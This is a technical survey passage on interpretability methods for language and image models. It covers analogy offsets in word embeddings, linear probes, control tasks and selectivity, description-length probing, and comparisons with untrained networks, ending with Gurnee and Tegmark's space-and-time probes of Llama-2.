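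Researchers accept this algebra but disagree about why the ratios should match and how closely they do. Allen and Hospedales (2019) proposed an explanation based on paraphrase, which Allen (2022) develops further in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. In their account, the analogy holds if the words around "king" and "woman", when the two appear together, have nearly the same distribution as the words around "man" and "queen" when those appear together.

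Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked this on a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. Only 16% of the necessary word pairs appeared together within a five-word window, although embeddings trained on the same text with the same window did about as well on BATS as expected. For each pair that did appear, they ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how well they paraphrased it. The pair that the theory requires had an average rank between 0.7 million and 52 million, depending on the relation. Those ranks are mostly better than chance, but far too poor to explain how the analogy test picks one word from a whole vocabulary.

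Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation that doesn't need the four words to appear together. They describe each word by a list of attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, with values of +1 or −1. They then assume that each attribute influences a word's neighbours independently of the others. Probabilities for independent influences multiply, so their logarithms add:

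PMI(i, j) = Σₖ [δₖ + ηₖ(αᵢₖ + αⱼₖ) + γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ]

Here αᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for word i, and δₖ, ηₖ and γₖ are constants for that attribute. Changing attribute k of word i from −1 to +1 changes the PMI with word j by

2ηₖ + 2γₖ αⱼₖ

The other attributes of word i don't appear in this expression. Changing masculine to feminine has the same effect on "king" as on "man", so the offsets are exactly parallel, however strong each attribute is.

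The theory explains several otherwise puzzling observations. Analogies work better in embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios than in embeddings built from the ratios themselves, for which the model gives exact analogies only under restrictive conditions. Analogies also survive when all the word pairs that exemplify the relation, such as king with queen, are removed from the corpus. In simulations, Korchinski and colleagues found that the structure persisted after they added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words. The theory also suggests that lexical relations scored so poorly on pairing consistency because synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" don't differ in any attribute that would also distinguish another pair of synonyms.

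They criticise an older family of theories for assuming that word meanings are spread evenly in all directions of some underlying space. The eigenvalues of the PMI matrix (the strengths of its main patterns) would then be identical, but the measured values vary widely. Their own assumption that attributes are independent is also an idealisation. Their evidence from Wikipedia is accuracy at completing analogies, which reflects both the similarity between offsets and the similarity between the words in each pair. Comparing the real pairs with shuffled ones would test the theory more directly.

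More recent theoretical work covers language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the co-occurrence account to hierarchies of concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) places more emphasis on the training objective and on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

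*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derives constant offsets from the structure of sentences. It models an activation as a sum of terms, each binding a word to its role, such as "chef" to *object*. Changing the object from "chef" to "linguist" replaces only one term, so it should shift the activation by the same amount in every sentence. In ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, offsets between such sentences had a cosine of 0.89, far higher than anything in word2vec. However, these sentences all follow one template, and the same two words change places each time. The traditional claim is harder to satisfy because it requires "king" and "queen" to differ in the same way as two other words.

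### Word pairs in a language model

A language model has its own table of word vectors in its last step. It multiplies the final activation λ(x), for a text x, by an *unembedding vector* γ(y) for each possible next token y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

For two possible next words, this gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the offset from king to queen is parallel to the one from man to woman, the two log ratios are proportional across all texts. *All or None* (2024) also proves the converse, but only within one subspace. Outside it, the offsets may point in different directions. The link between log ratios and parallel offsets therefore holds in the output layer of a language model as well as in word embeddings.

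Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for such offsets in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with 4,096-dimensional vectors. They tested 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from BATS, including male ⇒ female and verb ⇒ past tense. Four were translations between languages, and one was common ⇒ rare synonym. For each concept they took these steps:

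1. Compute the offset of every word pair.
2. Leave out one pair and average the offsets of the others, to estimate the concept's direction.
3. Project the omitted pair's offset onto that direction, and repeat for every pair.
4. Do the same with the offsets of 100,000 randomly sampled word pairs, and compare the two distributions.

The real pairs were substantially more aligned with the direction for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as bus and seats. Leaving out the pair under test prevents each offset from being partly compared with itself.

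However, the baseline uses random pairs, not shuffled ones. The words in a random pair come from no particular category, so the pair differs from Austria–Vienna both in how the words are matched and in what kinds of words they are. In word2vec, random pairs had an offset concentration of zero, while deliberately mismatched categories reached .260. Countries paired with the wrong capitals would probably also pass Park's comparison. The experiment is good evidence that capitals differ from countries along a common direction, but it doesn't show whether moving Austria along that direction leads to Vienna or just to any capital.

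How much it matters to match each word with its counterpart depends on the concept. For gender or capitalisation, the difference between the two classes is more or less what people mean by the concept, and a probe that only has to tell masculine from feminine words doesn't need the matching. "Capital of" is a relation between particular words, so very little of it is left without the matching. The matching also matters for edits, since an edit meant to turn "king" into "queen" shouldn't produce "actress".

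*Analogies minus analogy test* has the closest available check on shuffled pairs, and it also covers the word tables of two early language models. GPT-2's pairing consistency was .651 for inflections and .732 for derivations, but only .513 for facts and .508 for lexical relations. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored .569 for facts and .517 for lexical relations. LLaMA-2 is much newer and larger than both, so its scores may well be higher. Still, GPT-2's offsets for facts are slightly concentrated (.071) and almost completely inconsistent in their pairing, and a comparison with random pairs can't detect that combination.

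The word lists are also short. LLaMA-2 splits many words into pieces ("princess" becomes "prin" and "cess"), and Park and colleagues could use only words that are single tokens. This left 15 pairs for capitals, 11 for gender and 4 for possessive pronouns, the shortest list. Some of the tokens are also ambiguous. For example, "est" is French for "east" but also the beginning of "estuary". The researchers say this ambiguity adds a lot of noise, which would tend to make offsets look less consistent than they are.

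Later studies have kept the same baseline. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) applies the method to part–whole relations and compares the results with randomly selected pairs. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does the same for translations in Qwen3-4B, where English–French offsets were clearly aligned and Dutch–Swedish ones less so. But shuffling is also feasible. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Guo and colleagues randomly reassigned attributes such as gender, age and occupation among embeddings and found that the real assignments were significantly more linear than the permuted ones.

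### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular

Park and colleagues made another claim, about the angles between different concepts. Concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should have perpendicular directions, and in their measurements most did. They didn't use the ordinary dot product for this. They first rescaled the space so that the vocabulary's vectors spread out equally in every direction, an operation known as *whitening*:

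⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along an axis, their cosine is a single coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

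Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, showed that such results can appear even with random words. They used the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group, which had found perpendicular directions for hierarchies such as animal and mammal in the model Gemma-2B. They replaced the animals with emotion words, and then with categories of completely random words, and the plots looked much the same. Even joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, though one might expect them to be opposites. A longer version, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* (2024), found the same geometry in an untrained table of word vectors. It also explains that when there are no more words than dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then satisfies the predicted relationships.

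In a reply below the original post, Park's group estimated the cosine between joy and sadness at 0.22, well above the random level. They argued that the two needn't be opposites because some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. They conceded that the first version of their hierarchy paper lacked baselines, and added shuffled ones. When they used separate data to estimate each concept, only the real hierarchies still gave perpendicular vectors.

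Lee and colleagues are not persuaded. The hierarchy test asks whether (mammal − animal) is perpendicular to animal. If a random vector r takes the place of animal, the product is

(mammal − r) · r = mammal · r − ‖r‖² ≈ −‖r‖²

This can't be zero, so the random baseline was bound to fail. That objection applies more clearly to random parents than to the shuffled data, but either way an angle near 90° is poor evidence of structure. The departures from 90° in Park's original results are more informative. For instance, English ⇒ French is clearly not perpendicular to French ⇒ German or French ⇒ Spanish, which also involve French.

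None of this explains away parallel offsets within a concept, because random vectors aren't parallel. It does show why random pairs are a weak baseline. With a typical random cosine of 0.016, offsets with an average cosine of only 0.1 would score about six times higher than random pairs but still be almost perpendicular to one another.

### Relations as linear maps

A constant offset is the most rigid way to get from a subject to an object. A *linear relational map* allows more:

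h(object) ≈ W h(subject) + b

The matrix W can stretch and rotate the subject's activation before b shifts it. If W leaves the activation unchanged, the map just adds the constant offset b. A relation can therefore fail every test for parallel offsets and still be linear in this looser sense. The drawback is that the map is much more flexible, since for 4,096-dimensional activations W has almost 17 million numbers to fit, compared with 4,096 for an offset.

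As Lee and colleagues report, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that linear maps capture some relations well, such as country–capital, but not others, such as company–CEO, even though the model had learned both kinds of fact. A language model can therefore learn a relation without representing it as a linear map, so correct answers about CEOs are not evidence that such a map exists.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fitted linear maps from concepts to their parents in a hierarchy, then shuffled the parents in the test data so that each concept had a wrong one from the same relation. Accuracy fell from 84% to 1.8% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 74% to 1.6% in Qwen3 14B, with similar drops in two other models. The maps must therefore pick out particular parents and not just the right category. But part of the drop is guaranteed, since a map that gives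 the correct parent 84% of the time can match a wrong one at most 16% of the time. Fitting a new map to the shuffled pairs would be a harder test, because it would show how much such a flexible map can learn from arbitrary matches.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied what distinguishes linear relations from other relations. In the open models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they fitted linear maps from the subject's activation in an intermediate layer to the object's in the final layer. They found that linear maps tended to emerge only where subject and object often appeared together in the training data. It is still unknown whether this frequency causes the linear structure and whether anything else is needed.

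This finding seems to conflict with the theory of independent attributes, in which offsets stay parallel even if king and queen never appear together. They could both be right, since gender affects the contexts in which thousands of words appear, while a model has to learn the name of a company's CEO from text that mentions both. If so, a direction for gender or plurals could form even when some word pairs never appear together in the training data, but linear maps for individual facts would be least reliable for obscure subjects.

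## Checking whether the probe learned the task itself

Shuffling word pairs shows how much of a result remains when the words are wrongly matched. Probes need a similar check because they learn from labelled examples, so a high score may come from what the probe learned rather than from how the model arranges its activations. The standard check is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. This exposes probes that could have succeeded by memorising, but researchers sometimes conclude more from a good result than the check supports.

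### How much a linear probe can memorise

In a plane, a straight line can split three points into two groups in all eight possible ways, as long as the points don't lie on one line. It can split four points in 14 of the 16 ways. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general count. For p points in d dimensions and a linear probe with a bias term (which acts as one extra dimension), it is

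separable labellings = 2 Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ (p − 1 choose i)

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, with no accidental alignments. When p is at most d + 1, it gives 2ᵖ, so every possible labelling is linearly separable. Many current models have 4,096-dimensional activations, so a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 4,097 such points even if the labels are random. Beyond that, the share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly, from practically all at 7,500 points to half at 8,194 and practically none at 9,000. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the concept being probed.

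Testing on held-out examples solves this problem only if the probe can't label them using what it memorised in training. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. If a probe can recognise words from their activations, it can memorise each word's usual tag, such as determiner for "the", and score well on new sentences whether or not the model represents parts of speech.

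### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word vectors, and used newspaper text in which people had given each word one of 45 tags. They built the control task as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag, keeping the overall frequencies of the real tags.
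2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with the random tags.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the *selectivity*.

Each word has to keep the same random tag wherever it occurs, so that a probe that memorises perfectly can correctly tag every word it saw in training. If each occurrence had its own random tag, the training sentences would not help with new ones, and any probe would score at chance.

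| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 points on the random tags, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. The linear probe can memorise too, since it scores 71% on the random tags, which can't be learned any other way.

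Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to limit what a probe can memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also worked for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped at the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but didn't reliably help. Stopping training early made little difference on this task.

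The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A multilayer probe reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, but it scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the multilayer probe, because some of the grammatical information may not be linearly readable. That is reasonable for someone asking what ELMo encodes in any form, but only the linear probe's score is relevant to a claim about directions.

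### Why selectivity changed the ranking of layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0.

They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise individual words and use them as a shortcut to predicting the tags. This shortcut is harder to use in the second layer, yet the probe does almost as well there.

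Between the two layers, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random tags, so selectivity rises only because the probe does worse on the control task. A layer could therefore become more selective just by losing information about word identity, without representing parts of speech any better. Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but it is much less reliable for comparing layers or models.

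### The objection that probing can't find anything new

A more basic objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They take the aim of probing to be measuring *mutual information*, which is how much the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the activation. A language model computes its activations only from the sentence, and processing data can't add information about the label, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain with continuous numbers, you can also recover the sentence from them, so they contain the same amount. This holds for any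 model and any property of the text.

It follows that "does the model contain this information?" is an empty question. Researchers also shouldn't deliberately weaken their probes, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view, extracting a property is no different from learning the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. It gives each word only one random tag, whereas in real tagging a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning a vocabulary is largely memorising.

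The theorem is correct, but it reveals little about representation. A reversible cipher also preserves all the information in a sentence, and nobody would say that the ciphertext represents parts of speech. People want to know how easy the information is to use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*, but they don't offer one. Their experiments show why this matters. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for that word, but the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of eleven languages because real probes are imperfect and have limited data.

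Under the linear representation hypothesis, a property is easy to read in the sense that a weighted sum is enough to read it. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum is therefore part of the claim being tested. But a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers is still flexible, as the count of separable labellings shows, so the amount of training data the probe needs also matters.

### Measuring effort by description length

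In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send so that Bob can reconstruct all the labels. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she needs to send few.

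Their *online code* needs only an ordinary probe:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, from the same random starting point, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.
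4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%. Two probes with the same final accuracy can have very different code lengths, because a probe that needs half the data before it predicts well makes the first half expensive.

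They reused Hewitt and Liang's data and random tags, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

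On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. The probe could learn them, but only with far more data. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs on this layer, while ranking them by code length always gave the right order.

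Voita and Titov also used a second code that counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly and removes unneeded units during training. On the language model's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Both methods indicate that the real tags have a simple relationship to the activations, unlike the random ones.

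Code length also helps with the disputed ranking of layers, and it suggests that the first layer is better for parts of speech. The real tags had the shortest code in the first layer for all five random seeds, although accuracy was sometimes higher in the second. Subtracting the real code length from the random one would still favour the second layer, by 602 kilobits to 419, again because random tags are harder to learn there.

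Description length depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, as well as on the activations. These probes were nonlinear, so the short codes aren't evidence of a direction. An auditor can apply the online code just as easily to a linear probe, and it is probably the best available measure of how readily such a probe learns a property.

### Control accuracy depends on the model too

A probe trained on a control task must learn the random list of tags itself, because no model could have seen the list in training. But to use the list, the probe must also identify each word, and it gets that information from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task is therefore true only of the list.

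In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a *prefix* instead of a classifier on GPT-2's activations. A prefix is a set of vectors placed before the input that leads the frozen model to output the tag itself. The prefix reached 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, for a selectivity of 19.8. A linear probe reached 89.6% and 48.8%, for a selectivity of 40.8. The prefix did better than the linear probe on the real tags but had the lowest selectivity of any method they tried.

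They then ran the control task on GPT-2 with random weights. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and the prefix's fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, barely above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The prefix could memorise almost nothing on its own. It had done well before because it could use the trained model's ability to recognise words.

A high control score can therefore mean that the probe is powerful, that word identity is easy to read, or both, so selectivity doesn't cleanly measure the probe's capacity. Low selectivity is still a good reason to distrust a high task score, because the shortcut is available either way.

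### Designing a control for a current model

Random tags for words are often the wrong control for probes of current models, most of which don't predict parts of speech. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument about probes for counting characters. The right control depends on what the probe could memorise or infer instead of the property, such as the question, the template or the position in the text.

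Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide a good example. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They took the activation at each token of the chain and patched it into a second run whose prompt asked for only the answer. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. In Llama, 17% of the activations were recovering. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation alone and tested it on questions it had not seen in training.

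The obvious shortcut is position. Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out how far along the chain it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes for every task:

- The *origin control* gives all activations at the same position one random label, for instance "recovering" for every 12th token. It has the structure of Hewitt and Liang's control, with positions in place of words, and measures how well the probe can recognise positions and memorise arbitrary labels for them.
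- The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still profit from knowing the position, but from nothing else.

Averaged over the 25 tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
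| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The last row is the most informative: knowing the position raises the score only about 0.05 above chance, so position explains very little of the real score. The averages don't show that Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement, where it scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

A probe could also beat the within-position control by recognising easy questions, because the control mixes the labels of different questions, and most activations from easy questions may recover the answer. Scoring the probe separately within each question would test this.

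Three practical points follow from this and other recent work. First, whatever receives a random label must recur in the test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in an image benchmark its own random answer and cross-validates the probe. If a question appears only once, the probe can't learn its random answer from the other questions, so the control must score near chance and selectivity is little more than accuracy minus chance. Shuffling labels across all examples has the same weakness. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has memorised a text, the shuffled control stayed near 0.5. A control for how easily the probe could tell the texts apart reached about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. The real score beat both controls, but by much less over the second than over the shuffle.

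Second, the control labels should keep any patterns that the real labels have for uninteresting reasons. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so the labels still follow a realistic order. The control probes scored as well as position alone would predict, between 18% and 50% depending on the task, while the real probes scored at least 94%.

Third, papers should report both scores and the difference between them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six models for facts such as the colour of an object, and counted a probe as right if the answer was among its top ten words. The colour probes scored between 82% and 88%, but their controls scored between 88% and 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by listing them all. The control prevented six false positives. The paper concludes that no structure specific to the object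 is recoverable. This conclusion is too strong, because a test on which random labels score 90% has little room to detect any. A stricter score, such as whether the probe's top word is right, would be more informative.

Differences between scores are also hard to interpret when the score is R², which has no lower bound. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to track 12 properties, five of them numerical, through the training of two Pythia models. If a control probe's R² on held-out text is −0.2, selectivity is 0.2 higher than the real probe's R², only because the control did badly.

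There is no standard threshold for selectivity. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) accepted a probe with a selectivity of 33 points because that was in line with earlier work, while *Steerable but Not Decodable* required only 5 points. A more informative test is to vary the probe's size, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does for robot-control models, and check whether the gap between its performance on real and shuffled labels persists.

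### Random labels don't reveal confounding

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in claiming that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes that property. Suppose that every favourable review in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark and no unfavourable one does. A linear sentiment probe that reads only the punctuation will score 100%. A control probe trained on random labels will do badly, because those labels are unrelated to punctuation. Selectivity will therefore be high, even though the sentiment probe has detected only punctuation in the activations.

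Randomising the labels breaks their connection with both the concept and anything correlated with it, so the control can't distinguish between the two. Mehrafarin and Konstas could rule out position because they suspected it and kept it in the shuffled labels. The same method would miss a confounder nobody had thought of. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels only to check whether labels and activations are associated at all, and adds a separate classifier that takes only the text as input.

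## Comparing with untrained networks and simpler text features

Control tasks test a probe by replacing the labels while keeping the model's activations. Researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the model with an untrained network of the same architecture or with something much simpler, such as a table of word vectors. If a probe on the replacement scores nearly as well, the original probe's success is little evidence of what the model learned. The locations of places are among the best-known examples of linear structure in language models, but a probe on averaged word vectors reaches more than half the R² of a probe on Llama-2-7B.

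### Why random networks are easy to read

Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of the classical result behind their warning about probes. Suppose that a property z of an input x equals an average over units with random weights ω:

z(x) = E over ω of [ β(ω) ψ(x, ω) ]

Here ψ(x, ω) is the output of a unit with weights ω, and β(ω) is how much that unit should count. An untrained network with d units contains a random sample of such units, so it can estimate the average the way an opinion poll does:

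z(x) ≈ (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x, ωᵢ)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe computes. Even without training the network, the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have, R is the typical size of β, and d is the network's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the bound. A property that changes abruptly with the input needs a larger R, and so more units to keep the same bound.

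The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and the probe still needs enough examples to find them. The property must also be a smooth function of the input, such as the position of an object in a picture. The theorem doesn't cover the latitude of Lyon, because the letters of "Lyon" don't determine it, so a language model has to learn facts like this from training.

### Three tests beyond the forward probe

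Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests, which look at how the properties fit into the rest of the representation:

- *Reverse predictivity* is the reverse R², the share of the activations' variance that the properties predict. If a 100-dimensional activation gives two coordinates to two properties and 98 to unrelated things, all with equal variance, forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is 0.02.
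- *Spectral concentration* measures whether the properties lie in the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It takes as many leading components as there are independent properties, rescales them to equal variance, and computes the reverse R² for those alone.
- *Transfer* is the performance of a probe trained under one condition and tested under another.

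Reverse R² has a ceiling, since r properties can account linearly for at most r dimensions:

ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components, largest first.

In their simulation, the researchers passed points in a square through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a small network. After training with a penalty on large weights, the network's activations formed a flat plane, with 99.6% of the variance in two components. In the untrained network, the activations formed a saddle-shaped surface, and the top two components held about 25% of the variance. Reverse R² distinguished the trained network from the untrained one at every width, but the other tests were less reliable for wide networks. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024. At large widths, probes trained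 on the middle of the square also worked at the edges almost as well for the untrained network as for the trained one.

### Trained and untrained image models

For a real model, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals in two styles, one underwater and one Western, and probed DINOv3 for the 12 numbers that fix everyone's position. They then repeated the analysis on the same architecture with random weights:

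| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The penalty in the first two rows discourages large probe weights. The random network's activations vary much less, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty lowers the random network's score. Tuning the penalty separately for each network cut the trained model's lead from 0.55 to 0.25. The lead also shrinks as models grow. Across the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, the random networks scored 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74, while the trained ones stayed between 0.86 and 0.91. A large model's above-chance score could therefore be due mostly to its width.

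Changing the drawing style was a better test of training. With averages over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one, so the trained model still did better. But for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, the random version transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34).

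Kutluozen and colleagues also probed an even simpler baseline, the raw pixels of the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32. Forward R² was 0.995 and reverse R² was 0.17. DINOv3 clearly beats its own random weights, but its reverse R² is barely higher than the pixels' and its forward R² is lower. This comparison counts less against DINOv3 because each person and animal moves within its own lane, which makes position unusually easy to read from pixels.

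Reverse R² is a poor measure of quality. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the random DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. The random network scored high because its features stay close to the image, and a few factors account for much of the variation in such plain images. A feature can also score low even if the model represents it faithfully, either because it is active on only a few inputs and so contributes little variance, or because it follows a curve and so isn't a linear function of the property. These results all come from image models, and the numbers may not carry over to text.

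### Random language models still know the words

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes to compare a probe with the same probe on many randomly initialised copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

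With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, can also give similar results on trained and random networks.

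The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. Random layers mix up the activations but preserve the identity of the words, so a probe can still learn from examples that "awful" is bad. The test also used only 1,000 sentences, so it could easily miss a modest advantage. BERT's lead over the random copies grew in later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against taking the part-of-speech result as evidence that BERT lacks this information, since much of it is already in the word vectors.

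Other comparisons show a clearer benefit from training. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), models with random weights did better than always guessing the most common label, but far worse than trained models. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that probes for parts of speech needed 14 dimensions in the first layer of an untrained BERT and 5 in the trained one. The probes were also less accurate on untrained networks. Training can therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed to read a property, even when a probe can already read it from an untrained network.

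### Probing Llama-2 for places and dates

The most cited evidence for linear world knowledge comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with US and New York locations, works of entertainment and news headlines. They then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name or headline.

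Linear probes on the 70-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.015, which is good evidence that the information is linearly readable. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than "superficial statistics" and possessed "basic ingredients of a world model".

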